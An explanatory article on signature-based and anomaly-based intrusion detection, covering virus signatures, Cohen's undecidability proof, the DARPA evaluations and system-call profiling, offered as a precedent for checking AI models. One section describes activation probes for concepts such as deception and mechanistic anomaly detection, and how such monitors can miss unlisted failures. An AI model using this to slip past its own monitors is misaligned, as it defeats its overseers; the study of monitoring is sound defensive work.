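# Signature and anomaly detection in computer security as a precedent for checking AI models

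## The two ways to detect an attack, and the question they raise for AI models

Intrusion detection means monitoring events on a computer or network for signs of an attack or another breach of the rules. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2007, lists possible causes including malicious programs, outsiders who break in over the internet, and authorised users who abuse their access. Software does most of the searching because the logs are too long for a person to read. It works in one of two ways, or both at once.

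Signature-based detection uses a list of patterns, called signatures, that each identify a known attack or malicious program. People write the signatures by studying these attacks and programs, and the detector raises an alarm whenever something matches one. For example, when a user downloads an email attachment, a virus scanner compares the file with a database of patterns from known viruses and blocks it if it finds a match. Otherwise, the file opens. Anything that matches no signature therefore passes by default, including a virus too new to be on the list.

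Anomaly-based detection software observes a user, a program or a network for a while, builds a profile of what is normal there, and raises an alarm when activity departs far enough from that profile. Suppose an accountant's work account logs in on weekdays between eight and nine and opens the same few dozen spreadsheets for months. Then one Sunday at 3 a.m. it logs in and copies the whole customer database. This departure from habit is enough to set off the alarm, even if the accountant has permission to copy the database and no list of attacks mentions doing so. Unlike signature-based detection, this method treats anything unfamiliar as suspect, including the work of an accountant who really is working through the weekend to meet a tax deadline.

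In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson compares the strengths and weaknesses of the two methods. He writes that signatures should detect known attacks quickly and efficiently, but they have trouble with unknown ones, and someone has to keep updating the database. Profiles should catch novel attacks, as well as abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to describe in a rule. However, they use up computing resources, and a patient attacker may train the system to treat his activity as normal. Axelsson doesn't list false alarms among these drawbacks, but the rest of the paper is about them.

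Older papers often call signature-based detection "misuse detection". The term is best avoided because some writers use it for the whole field. For example, *The Future of Misuse Detection*, a retrospective column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, applies it to the detection of attacks, insider abuse and malicious software by any method.

### Where the two methods came from

Axelsson dates the field to *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), by the consultancy James P. Anderson Co. A client's machines already kept audit trails (logs of who ran which job and used which files), largely for accounting. The consultancy proposed using these logs to work out what was normal for each user and to report exceptions to a security officer. SRI International, a research institute in California, began a statistical study of such logs in 1983, and according to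 SRI's own *History*, the study showed that behaviour profiles could distinguish one user from another. Dorothy Denning and Peter Neumann developed a model of a real-time detector at SRI in 1984 and 1985, and Denning published "An Intrusion-Detection Model" in 1987. SRI built its prototype, the Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES), on the hypothesis that anyone who exploits a weakness in a system has to use the system abnormally. *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) described a version that combined learned profiles with hand-written rules about known intrusions. Axelsson credits the proposal to combine the methods to two 1988 papers, one by Halme and Kahn and one by Lunt. SRI's next system, NIDES, kept both methods. *Next-generation Intrusion Detection Expert System (NIDES)* (Debra Anderson, Frivold and Valdes, 1995) explained that profiles can reveal an intruder who exploits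 an unknown weakness, while explicit rules are more efficient for catching someone who exploits a known one.

The argument for combining the two methods is that they suit different kinds of intruder. Lunt and colleagues considered each of the kinds that James P. Anderson Co. had distinguished. An outsider guessing passwords leaves a trail of failed logins, which a rule can describe in advance. A masquerader, who has stolen a colleague's password, breaks no rule that the machine can detect but probably works differently from the colleague, so a profile of the colleague's usual behaviour might reveal the intrusion. Employees who misuse their own access are harder to detect. The SRI team planned to compare each user with others in the same job, and to add rules against conduct that the organisation would not accept from anyone. A clandestine user has enough control of the machine to switch off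 or evade the logging, and the team did not claim that IDES would ever be effective against this kind of intruder.

In its 1980 report, James P. Anderson Co. also thought that no satisfactory statistical method would detect an authorised user who oversteps only slightly, for example by printing Snoopy calendars or extracting two more records than the job needs. An anomaly detector can only catch bad behaviour that looks unusual in the logged data, however good its statistics are.

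Decades later, members of the SRI projects were still unhappy with the state of attack detection. Their column in Communications of the ACM lists incomplete methods, too many false positives and false negatives, profiles that shift over time, and insiders who train the profile to accept them. They judge the techniques to be intrinsically limited. They base this judgment on experience rather than measurements, but they had built both kinds of detector and run them side by side.

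### How to measure a detector

One made-up example is enough to define the few measures needed to compare detectors. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 cases. A case might be a file, a login session or, for an AI model, one answer to one prompt. Someone has independently established which cases are attacks.

| | Real attack | Harmless | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| No alarm | 10 | 931 | 941 |
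| All cases | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Fifty of the 1,000 cases are attacks, so the base rate is 5%. The detector raises an alarm on 40 of the 50, a detection rate (also called "recall" or "true positive rate" in machine learning) of 80%. It also raises an alarm on 19 of the 950 harmless cases, a false-alarm rate of 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 40 out of 59, or 68%.

Axelsson calls precision the Bayesian detection rate. In his notation, the detection rate is P(A|I), the probability of an alarm given an intrusion, and precision is P(I|A), the probability of an intrusion given an alarm. A security officer responding to an alarm needs to know the precision, but a laboratory test on known attacks measures the detection rate. The term "false-alarm rate" can cause similar confusion, because it could mean the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, which is 2% in the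 table, or the share of alarms that are false, which is 32%. Axelsson defines it in the first sense, but in places he writes of a false alarm rate of 50% when he plainly means that half of all alarms are false. Here it always means the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm.

In a project called Safeguard, SRI used the statistical half of NIDES to profile programs instead of people, and then simulated programs masquerading as other programs. Anderson and colleagues report 101 detections in 130 opportunities, a detection rate of 78%, with 1.3% false positives. Precision can't be calculated from these two rates alone, because it also depends on how often programs masquerade on a working machine, and it falls as attacks get rarer.

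Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, which somebody has to choose. In an example from James P. Anderson Co., the firm counted five users' logins per hour on two days about twenty days apart. For each user, it squared the difference for each hour and added up the squares. The scores were 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41. With a threshold of 40, the security officer gets alarms for the third and fifth users. Lowering the threshold to 10 adds the fourth user, and raising it to 50 leaves only the third. The scores measure only how much each user's logins differed between the two days, and nothing in the example indicates that any of the five had done anything wrong.

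The same report also recommends examining any session that lies more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average for comparable sessions. If the measurements follow a bell curve, about 1% of ordinary sessions lie that far out. (The report gives the figure as 5%, which is correct for a threshold of 1.96.) The choice of threshold therefore sets a false-alarm rate even if there are no attacks, and a system that applies the test to several measurements gives each session several chances to be flagged.

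Moving the threshold of the detector in the table changes both how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a stricter setting catches 25 of the 50 attacks with 2 false alarms, and a looser one catches 45 with 95 false alarms. Precision is then 93% at the strict setting and 32% at the loose one. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the whole tradeoff by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nothing sets off an alarm, and ends at the top right, where everything does. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at the left edge, while the curve for random guessing follows the diagonal.

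Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, called AUROC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no choice of threshold, but for the same reason it can mislead. Joining the three settings above with straight lines, and extending the line to the two corners, gives an AUROC of about 0.94. About 0.86 of that 0.94 comes from false-alarm rates above 10%, where few people would want to run a detector on heavy traffic. Two detectors with equal AUROCs can differ greatly at the left edge of the curve, where false-alarm rates are low, and this is the part that matters for rare attacks. AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have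 poor precision.

### The question for AI models

The detectors described so far examine files and logs. With an AI model, a detector can also examine the computation that leads to an answer. A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Each layer often produces thousands of them for each word or piece of a word, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them. A single activation seldom means much to a person reading it.

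Researchers have nevertheless found patterns in them that correlate with recognisable concepts. A feature is a direction or a unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. A direction here is a weighted sum of the activations. If the sum tends to be high when the text is about Paris and low when it isn't, the weights define a candidate feature for Paris. The label researchers give a feature is their interpretation, and it may be wrong or only partly right.

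A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect whether a given concept is present. To build one for deception, for example, researchers label answers as deceptive or honest, record the model's activations as it processes each answer, and fit weights that separate the two groups. The probe then gives each new answer a score. With a threshold on that score, the probe becomes a detector with a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and its users have to choose where to set the threshold, as they would with any other detector.

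Developers who want to check a model this way can list worrying concepts, such as deception or an intention to cause harm, and test the model's internals for each. This is a listed-concept check, and it closely resembles a signature database because somebody has to think of a concept before anyone can build a probe for it. The resemblance may be only partial, since a signature is a pattern that someone wrote out, while a probe learns from examples and might respond to cases unlike any of them. If a model goes wrong in a way that nobody has named, does a check made up only of listed concepts miss the failure, as a virus scanner misses a new virus?

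Anomaly detection also has a counterpart for AI models, called mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers record how a model's internals behave on cases they trust, then flag any later output that the model produced by unusual internal processing. They don't specify in advance what kind of trouble they are looking for, so in principle the method could catch a failure that nobody had listed. But it could also flag every harmless new request, as the accountant's weekend work would set off an alarm, and it could miss a failure that involves no unusual processing, much as the audit trail missed the Snoopy calendars. Would looking for anomalies be any better than working from a list?

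## How signature matching works, and how much it misses

A good signature appears in every copy of a malicious program and in no harmless program. Finding such a pattern takes skilled work, which can only start once somebody has captured a copy of the malicious program.

### From a captured virus to an update

In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, the IBM researcher Jeffrey Kephart described how antivirus companies produced signatures in the early 1990s. Whoever discovered a new virus soon passed it to an informal, international group of collectors, many of whom worked for these companies. An expert then translated the virus's bytes into readable instructions and worked out what it did and how it attached itself to other programs. The expert picked from these instructions a sequence of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes that every copy of the virus would contain and that legitimate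 programs probably wouldn't. The company added this signature to its scanner, along with a method for removing the virus from infected programs, and sent the update to its customers.

On a customer's computer, the scanner searches program files, memory and the part of the disk that the machine reads at startup. A match identifies the virus and its location, and a repair program can then try to remove it. Searching for a short sequence of bytes takes less time and memory than comparing the whole virus. It also catches modified versions if those bytes are unchanged.

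A virus can keep spreading while customers wait for its signature. According to Kephart, analysing one virus sometimes took several hours or days, at a time when two or three new ones appeared every day. Updates typically came out monthly, and many customers were running software more than a year out of date, so a scanner could miss a virus even though the scanner's maker already had a signature for it. The internet worm of 1988, by comparison, reached hundreds or perhaps thousands of machines in less than a day.

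Kephart doubted that human experts could keep up with new viruses. About 2,000 DOS viruses were circulating among collectors, and their number had grown exponentially for several years. If the trend held, there would be 10 million by January 2000, although he warned readers to be very sceptical of this extrapolation. IBM responded by automating the work. In the patent *Automatic immune system for computers and computer networks*, Arnold, Chess and Kephart described a system that detects a suspected virus, extracts a signature from it, adds the signature to the database and scans for further copies.

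### Choosing bytes that harmless programs don't contain

The longer a signature is, the less likely it is to match a harmless file by chance. A byte has 256 possible values. If the bytes in programs were random, a particular 4-byte pattern would have a 1 in 256⁴ chance of matching at any given position, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A scanner that searched 10¹² bytes of harmless files (a terabyte) could then expect this many false matches:

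10¹² / 256⁴ ≈ 233

For a 16-byte pattern, the expected number is 10¹² / 256¹⁶, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. In practice it would never happen.

Real programs are far from random, however. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, use the same few instructions at the start and end of many functions. Thousands of programs include identical copies of standard library routines, and many files contain long runs of zeros as padding. A signature made of 16 zeros would match a large share of the files on the disk. Choosing 16 bytes from a library routine that the virus's author used would be a less obvious mistake, because the scanner would flag every legitimate program that uses the same routine.

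Experts relied on their judgment to avoid such sequences, but Kephart writes that even the best sometimes chose badly. In 1994 he and William Arnold published a statistical method for choosing signatures, and IBM later built the method into its antivirus product. Kephart's patent, *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, describes the steps.

To produce more copies of the virus, an analyst first runs an infected program on an isolated machine and gives the virus decoy programs to infect. The software compares the resulting copies and discards any bytes that differ between them. It also discards data, such as text and screen images, leaving only instructions, because data is easier to change, both for the virus as it replicates and for people trying to evade scanners. Every block of consecutive bytes of a chosen length in the remaining code, typically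 12 to 36 bytes, is a candidate signature. A stretch of 1,000 unchanging bytes contains 985 candidates of 16 bytes.

The software then estimates how likely each candidate is to turn up in a harmless program. It does this with a corpus, a large collection of ordinary programs in common use on the same kind of computer. Just searching the corpus for each candidate wouldn't be enough. Most 16-byte candidates won't occur in it at all, and this reveals little about the many harmless programs outside the corpus. Shorter sequences recur often enough to count, so the method counts sequences of up to a maximum length, usually between 3 and 8 bytes, and builds its estimates for longer ones from these counts. For three bytes B₁, B₂ and B₃, the natural way to combine the shorter counts is:

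P(B₁B₂B₃) ≈ P(B₁B₂) × P(B₂B₃) / P(B₂)

Suppose B₁B₂ occurs at 1 position in 1,000, B₂B₃ at 1 in 2,000, and B₂ at 1 in 100. B₃ therefore follows B₂ one time in 20. If B₁ doesn't affect what follows B₂, the three bytes occur together at 1 position in 20,000. Random bytes would match at about 1 in 16.8 million, so assuming randomness would underestimate false matches by a factor of more than 800. Repeating this step gives estimates for longer sequences. If a longer sequence occurs in the corpus, the method takes a weighted average of its observed frequency and the estimate from its parts.

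Finally, the software keeps one or more of the candidates with the lowest estimated probabilities, if they fall below a threshold. Too high a threshold will make the scanner raise too many false alarms, while too low a threshold may leave the virus without a signature because no candidate qualifies. Analysts can also use the procedure to find risky signatures among those that human experts have already chosen.

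The quality of these estimates depends on the corpus. New compilers produce new code patterns, so Kephart recommends updating the counts as popular new programs appear. A harmless program unlike anything in the corpus may still set off an alarm.

Kephart thought that a false alarm could do much more harm than the virus. People delete good programs, lose hours or days of work, and may then stop using the scanner, which leaves them with no protection. A faulty update can do this to many customers at once. He also thought this was why a computer can't copy the body's immune system and attack whatever is unfamiliar, because users install harmless new software all the time, whereas the body seldom suffers from rejecting a harmless foreign substance.

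### How broad to make a signature

If a virus writer changes one byte of the code that an exact signature covers, the signature no longer matches. Scanners can accept a few wrong bytes, or use signatures with wildcards (positions where any byte matches), but then more harmless sequences match too. With one wrong byte allowed, a 16-byte signature matches 4,081 different sequences (the original, plus 255 alternatives at each of 16 positions). With two allowed, it matches about 7.8 million.

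Some of those 7.8 million sequences may be common in real programs, even though a match to any of them would be very rare if bytes were random. IBM's method therefore also estimates how often near matches occur in harmless code, and lets the user decide how much accuracy to give up to catch variants.

The narrowest signatures identify one exact file, and they miss it if any byte changes. One reason to use broader signatures is that a scanner takes longer to check each file against an enormous list of narrow ones. In a diploma thesis, Blichmann generated a single byte-based signature for the scanner ClamAV to cover a whole family of related malicious programs, then tested it for both false alarms and misses. An even broader rule, against any program that modifies other programs, would cover most viruses but also flag software installers and updaters.

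Broadening a signature has much the same effect as lowering a detector's threshold. A broader signature may catch attacks that nobody has listed, so it is too simple to say that signatures detect only known attacks. How much they miss depends partly on how broadly people write them.

### Self-changing viruses and Cohen's proof

Some viruses change so much that a fixed sequence of bytes can't identify them. An encrypted virus scrambles most of its code differently in each copy and carries a short routine to unscramble it. If that routine stays the same, it can serve as the signature. A polymorphic virus varies the routine as well, for example by adding instructions that have no effect, so its copies may share no sequence long enough to use as a signature.

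A signature can describe the pattern of variation instead. In *Automated Extraction of Polymorphic Virus Signatures using Abstract Interpretation*, Chaumette, Ly and Tabary use a grammar, a set of rules that describes all the forms a virus can take. They need only one sample and a little manual work to obtain the grammar, by analysing the part of the virus that produces the variations. They report no misses and very few false alarms, but only for a subclass of polymorphic viruses.

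The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every virus. He gave a short version of the argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and presented his theoretical results alongside experiments in *Computer Viruses* (1987). He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and always answers correctly whether the program is a virus. Now somebody else writes a program P that runs D on P itself and then does the opposite of what D predicts:

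- If D answers that P is a virus, P does nothing. It infects no other program, so it is not a virus and D is wrong.
- If D answers that P is not a virus, P infects other programs. It is a virus, and D is wrong again.

D therefore can't be perfect. Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case.

The proof rules out only a detector that never misses a virus, never raises a false alarm and always reaches an answer. Useful detectors that make occasional errors remain possible. The proof also does not imply that real detectors miss many viruses, because P is an artificial example that defeats one particular detector, and a different detector might catch it easily.

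3OHA's blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs Cohen's proof with a stronger result, that some single viruses are undetectable. Such a virus changes as it spreads and can come to include a copy of whichever detector it has to evade, so no error-free detector can recognise all of its forms. Both results apply to every kind of detection program, so they give no reason to prefer anomaly detection to signatures. They also can't show how much either method misses in practice, which researchers have to measure by running detectors on attacks and counting the misses.

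### The DARPA evaluations

The best-known early count comes from 1998, when MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The detectors searched network traffic and system logs, so their signatures described suspicious connections and commands rather than the bytes of a virus. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues write in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that they knew of no earlier evaluation that had compared many systems on a wide variety of attacks, measured both detection and false alarms in realistic traffic, and produced data other researchers could share.

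The team first considered recording traffic on a working network, but this would have exposed private information, which was impractical to remove completely, and live attacks might have damaged the system. They therefore simulated a small Air Force base. Software imitated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending email, browsing the web and logging in to remote machines, while a few real computers were set up to look like thousands. Over the whole exercise, the team launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types against computers running versions of UNIX. *A Database of Computer Attacks for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kendall, 1999), an MIT thesis, documents the attacks.

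Six research groups took part. Three entered systems with hand-written signatures, and one entered a system that learned its rules from labelled examples. The fifth group's system examined nightly copies of the disks, and the sixth group's looked for anomalies. All the groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of traffic in which the organisers had labelled the attacks. They then received two weeks of unlabelled traffic containing 120 attacks, some of types that had not appeared in training, and reported which sessions they thought were attacks.

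The results for systems that monitored network traffic varied greatly between four categories of attack:

| Category | Attacks in the test | Best detection rates | New attack types compared with old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (overloading or crashing a machine) | 43 | 65% | Much worse: below 25% detected |
| Probe (scanning a network for weak points) | 17 | Almost 97% | No significant difference |
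| User to root (an ordinary user takes full control) | 38 | Roughly 60–70% | No significant difference |
| Remote to local (an outsider gains access) | 22 | Below 35% | Much worse: below 25% detected |

The last column compares the average of the two best systems in each category at 10 false alarms a day. At that setting, they detected 63% to 93% of old attacks, meaning types that had appeared in training. The network carried about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so 10 false alarms a day is a false-alarm rate of about 0.015%.

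The abstract gives a milder figure for new attacks, with the best systems missing roughly half of those in the two weakest categories. That figure may refer to types of attack rather than individual attacks. The three leading systems all completely missed nine of the 15 new types: the four that the organisers had invented for the test and five of the other 11. On either count, the systems were much less reliable against new attacks in these categories than against old ones.

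Lippmann and colleagues thought some of the attacks the systems missed should have been relatively easy to detect. One sent about 10,000 identical emails to a single user within seconds, and another opened more than 100 simultaneous connections over a few minutes. Most systems also missed a variant of a known attack whose main difference from the training version was that the intruder downloaded smaller files.

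New user-to-root attacks evaded detection no more often than old ones because, although they exploited different weaknesses, many ended in the same way, with the attacker typing commands into a window that had full control of the machine. One system had learned to look for the prompt that appears in such a window, so it could detect an attack whose method it had never encountered. New probes also resembled old ones, since they too contacted many machines or ports in a short time. Detection thus depends less on whether an attack is new than on whether it leaves traces like those of earlier attacks.

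The evaluation was also a small test of whether learning from examples helps. The system that learned its rules detected 64% of all attacks at 20 false alarms a day. The best system with hand-written signatures detected about 75% with fewer than two, but it also had access to detailed logs from one of the machines. When both used only network traffic, their detection rates were similar, and neither approach was accurate on new attacks. This is a weak reason to doubt that a probe will recognise unlisted failures in an AI model just because it learned from examples, since the 1998 system learned from hand-picked features of network traffic and a probe learns from the model's activations.

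Badly chosen signatures did poorly even on attacks that used familiar methods. For comparison, the organisers included a simple system that, like many products of the time, counted suspicious keywords. Its 30 keywords included "passwd" and "permission denied". It caught fewer than 30% of user-to-root attacks, even when allowed 500 false alarms a day. The system performed about as well as the two best research systems on these attacks once the researchers had both added attack-specific keywords and trained it how much weight to give each keyword, but neither change was enough on its own.

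The anomaly detector had a narrower test, on 22 user-to-root attacks against the one machine that kept detailed logs. It detected all of them, with slightly more than 10 false alarms a day. The two systems with hand-written rules caught 77% and 91% of them, with less than one false alarm a day. The anomaly detector caught only two more attacks than the better of these and raised at least ten times as many false alarms. Lippmann and colleagues considered the result promising, but the test did not include remote-to-local and denial-of-service attacks, where signatures had done worst.

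Lincoln Laboratory ran a larger evaluation in 1999, with more than 18 detection systems and more than 56 types of attack. It added computers running Windows NT and attacks from inside the network. The organisers focused mainly on how well the systems detected new attacks, and they designed stealthy versions of old attacks to evade the systems that had taken part in 1998.

John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University criticised both rounds in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. He called some of the methods questionable, thought they might have biased the results, and complained that the organisers had published relatively little about how they validated the test data. These criticisms matter most for the false-alarm figures. The simulated users followed statistical profiles, and a program generated the text of some emails by imitating the word patterns of real ones. Real networks also carry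 traffic from faulty software, misconfigured machines and people doing things that no simulation designer thought of. If the simulation contained too little of this traffic, the detectors would have raised fewer false alarms than on a real network. The groups had also tuned their systems for weeks on traffic from the same simulator.

The difference between old and new attacks is harder to dismiss, because the detectors had to find both in the same simulated traffic. In the two weakest categories, detection fell by at least 38 percentage points, well beyond the margin of 12 to 18 points that Lippmann and colleagues calculated for their main results. The margin would be wider for old and new attacks separately, since there were fewer of each. The exact size of the drop means less, because it depends on which new attacks the organisers chose, and they had invented some that exploited weaknesses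 nobody had used before.

### Attacks that are newer than the signatures

A zero-day attack exploits a weakness before anyone has publicly disclosed it. *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks* (Holm, 2014) found that nobody had validated the common claim that signatures can't detect such attacks. Holm tested the claim by running 356 severe attacks against Snort, a widely used network detector, using an old set of its official rules. In theory, the rules should have covered 173 of the attacks, while the other 183 were newer than the rules. Because the newer attacks are now known, a researcher can use old rules to measure in a laboratory how a detector handles attacks that appear after its rules are written.

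Snort detected an average of 17% of the attacks that were new to its rules. Its overall detection rate was higher for attacks its rules should have covered. The usual claim that signatures cannot detect new attacks is therefore false if taken literally, although Snort missed most of them. One likely reason it caught some is that attackers reuse parts of earlier attacks, so a signature for an old attack can match a new one, as happened with the user-to-root attacks in 1998.

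The 17% detection rate alone can't establish how useful the rules are, because a broad rule may catch a new attack only by matching a lot of traffic, including harmless traffic. An old rule set is also an imperfect guide to future detection. Attackers can get Snort's rules, try a new attack against the current ones, and modify it until it raises no alarm. Attacks refined this way might evade detection more often than those in Holm's test.

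In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of the antivirus company Symantec studied how long real zero-day attacks go on before the public learns of the weakness. They used records of when files had appeared on 11 million computers, whose owners had agreed to share this information with Symantec. They searched the records for malicious files that exploited weaknesses which had since become public. If such a file had appeared on a computer before the weakness was disclosed, somebody had probably been using it in a zero-day attack.

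The researchers found 18 weaknesses that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to a zero-day attack. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. According to Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation*, the shortest lasted 19 days and the longest 30 months. The true durations may be longer, because an attack could have started earlier on computers outside the sample. The researchers could only find attacks whose files somebody had eventually identified as malicious, so the count excludes any that are still secret.

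The 312 days measure the time before public disclosure, not how long virus scanners missed the attacks. A scanner might block a malicious file long before anyone discloses the weakness it exploits, because the file resembles an older one or, in newer products, because of how it behaves. Disclosure also doesn't protect customers who haven't yet received a signature. The study shows that attackers can use a weakness for months or years before defenders in general know it exists, and during that time nobody can deliberately write a signature for it.

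A later study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used rare access to data on more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities to examine the weaknesses themselves rather than attacks on them. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that such weaknesses can go undetected for years. They may not be under attack for all of that time, so RAND's findings and the 312 days measure different things.

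Bilge and Dumitras also found that the number of attacks exploiting a weakness increased by up to 100,000 times after disclosure, when defenders can write signatures for them. A detector that misses most zero-day attacks may therefore still stop most attacks overall. It may not prevent most of the damage, though. As The Register (2012) notes, attackers often guard zero-day exploits closely because they are valuable, and somebody who has one can use it on the targets that matter most to them.

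## How anomaly detection works in computer security

The makers of an anomaly detector need only records of ordinary activity, and they set it up in five steps:

1. Choose what to measure, such as the number of files a user opens each day.
2. Record the measurements over a period that they believe is free of attacks.
3. Build a profile from the records, such as the average and the usual spread around it.
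4. Score new activity by its distance from the profile.
5. Set a threshold, and raise an alarm when a score exceeds it.

If the profile is too narrow, harmless variations will set off alarms. If it is too broad, attacks will fit inside it.

### Denning's statistical profiles

Denning's 1987 model applies this procedure with simple statistics. A subject is whoever acts on the system, usually a user or a program running on a user's behalf. An object is what the subject acts on, such as a file, a program or a printer. A measure is a number that describes the activity. It can be a count of events (files opened in a day), the time between two events (one login and the next), or the amount of a resource the subject used (processor time). A profile describes the usual values of a measure for one subject and object, or for groups of them.

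One of Denning's tests uses the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically fall from the mean. Suppose an accountant opens 26, 34, 30, 28, 32, 26, 34 and 30 files on eight working days. The mean is 30 and the standard deviation is 3. If the threshold is four standard deviations, the detector accepts anything from 18 to 42 files. A day with 45 files is (45 − 30) / 3 = 5 standard deviations above the mean, so the detector raises an alarm.

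The limit comes from each user's own records, so nobody has to decide in advance how many files are too many. However, this gives erratic users higher limits. A colleague who also averages 30 files a day, but with a standard deviation of 15, has an upper limit of 90.

How often harmless days set off an alarm depends on the pattern of activity as well as the threshold. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1 value in 16 can lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, whatever pattern the values follow. If they follow a bell curve, the figure is about 1 in 16,000. Daily file counts for an accountant who opens hundreds of files at the end of each quarter don't follow a bell curve, so the true figure could be anywhere up to 1 in 16, and the only way to find it is to run the detector on real activity.

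Testing each measure separately can also miss unusual combinations. It may be normal for a user to open 40 files in a day or to work for only an hour, but opening 40 files in that hour may be unusual. Detectors can catch this with a joint score such as the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the measures usually vary together.

### Profiling a program by its system calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues took the immune system as their model, as Kephart did. Like him, they recognised that harmless new software is also unfamiliar, and they dealt with this problem by profiling individual programs instead of people or whole machines.

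They chose programs that run with full control of the computer, such as sendmail, which delivers email, and lpr, which prints documents. An attacker who subverts one can do a lot of damage. Each program also has a narrow job and does it in much the same way every day, so its profile should stay accurate for longer than a person's would.

A running program uses system calls, which are requests to the operating system, to open files, send data and start other programs. The researchers recorded only the order of these calls, not other details such as their timing or which file the program opened.

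The method is easiest to follow in the slightly later version that Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji described in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998). Suppose that a program makes these calls during normal use (mmap makes a file's contents available in memory):

open, read, mmap, read, close

Moving a window three calls wide along this trace, one call at a time, gives three sequences to store in the profile: "open, read, mmap", "read, mmap, read" and "mmap, read, close". Later, the program makes these calls:

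open, read, mmap, read, write, close

The new trace has four windows:

| Window | In the profile? |
|---|---|
| open, read, mmap | Yes |
| read, mmap, read | Yes |
| mmap, read, write | No |
| read, write, close | No |

Two of the four windows are unfamiliar, a mismatch rate of 50%. The single extra call, write, caused both mismatches.

Hofmeyr and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar each window was by counting the positions where it differed from the most similar window in the profile. Here, "mmap, read, write" differs from "mmap, read, close" in one position, while "read, write, close" differs from its nearest match in two. The trace's score is the largest of these differences, 2 out of a possible 3. Unlike a count of mismatches, this score doesn't rise just because a program runs longer.

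The 1996 version instead stored pairs of calls and the distance between them, for example that mmap can come two places after open. In the traces above, four of the nine pairs are unfamiliar. Storing pairs makes the profile more permissive, because a window that has never occurred still counts as normal if all its pairs have, even if they occurred in different places.

### What the tests found

To build a profile of sendmail, Forrest and colleagues sent 112 test messages that varied in length, content, destination and other respects. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs, and almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. In the 1998 version, the profile consisted of 1,318 windows of ten calls each. The 53 system calls in the profile could form roughly 10¹⁷ such windows, though sendmail could never produce most of them. The small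 profile is still encouraging, because few attacks would have looked unfamiliar if ordinary use had filled it with most of the sequences that sendmail can produce.

The researchers then ran attacks and compared the resulting system calls with the profiles. These are the 1996 results for windows of six calls:

| Activity | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|
| Attack that makes sendmail add text to a protected file | 4.1% |
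| Attack that overflows part of sendmail's memory (four runs) | 1.5–4.2% |
| Attack that makes lpr overwrite a file | 1.4% |
| Attack through an old sendmail address called "decode" | 0.3% |
| Two failed attacks on sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Harmless fault: messages forwarded in a loop | 1.8% |

All the attacks caused some mismatches, although the detector had no information about any of them. But the experiment couldn't measure false alarms, because the researchers had kept adding test messages to the profile until ordinary mail produced no mismatches, and they didn't set a threshold for raising an alarm.

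For the 1998 paper, researchers recorded everyday use of lpr on 77 computers at MIT for two weeks, collecting 2,766 print jobs. With a profile built from 700 of these jobs, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 of the remaining jobs, or two a day. Building the profile from 1,400 jobs halved this to one a day. The researchers had set the threshold so that the detector would catch the one lpr attack they knew of. A subtler attack might have required a lower threshold, which would have caused more false alarms.

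Hofmeyr and colleagues were more willing to miss attacks than to raise false alarms, because extra layers of defence can make up for misses. If three detectors each miss 20% of attacks independently, all three miss only 0.8%. But if each raises one false alarm a day, the security officer gets three. The 0.8% is too low if an attack that evades one detector is likely to evade the others too.

A year later, *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) reported the broadest of these tests. It compared four ways to model the same kind of data, using several programs and much more activity from everyday use. The simplest method stored a list of windows, as in the worked example, and raised an alarm when enough of the last 20 windows were unfamiliar. The second method also treated very rare windows as unfamiliar. The third learned rules that predict the last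 call in a window from the earlier ones. The fourth used a hidden Markov model, which estimates how likely each call is, given the state the program seems to be in.

The researchers picked a threshold for each method that would detect more than 95% of attacks, averaged over the programs. The rule learner detected 95.3% and the other three methods detected 96.9%. The only attacks these three missed were two recordings of login programs with a hidden back door. The test was demanding because some of the recordings came from people who logged in normally, so the back door's code never ran.

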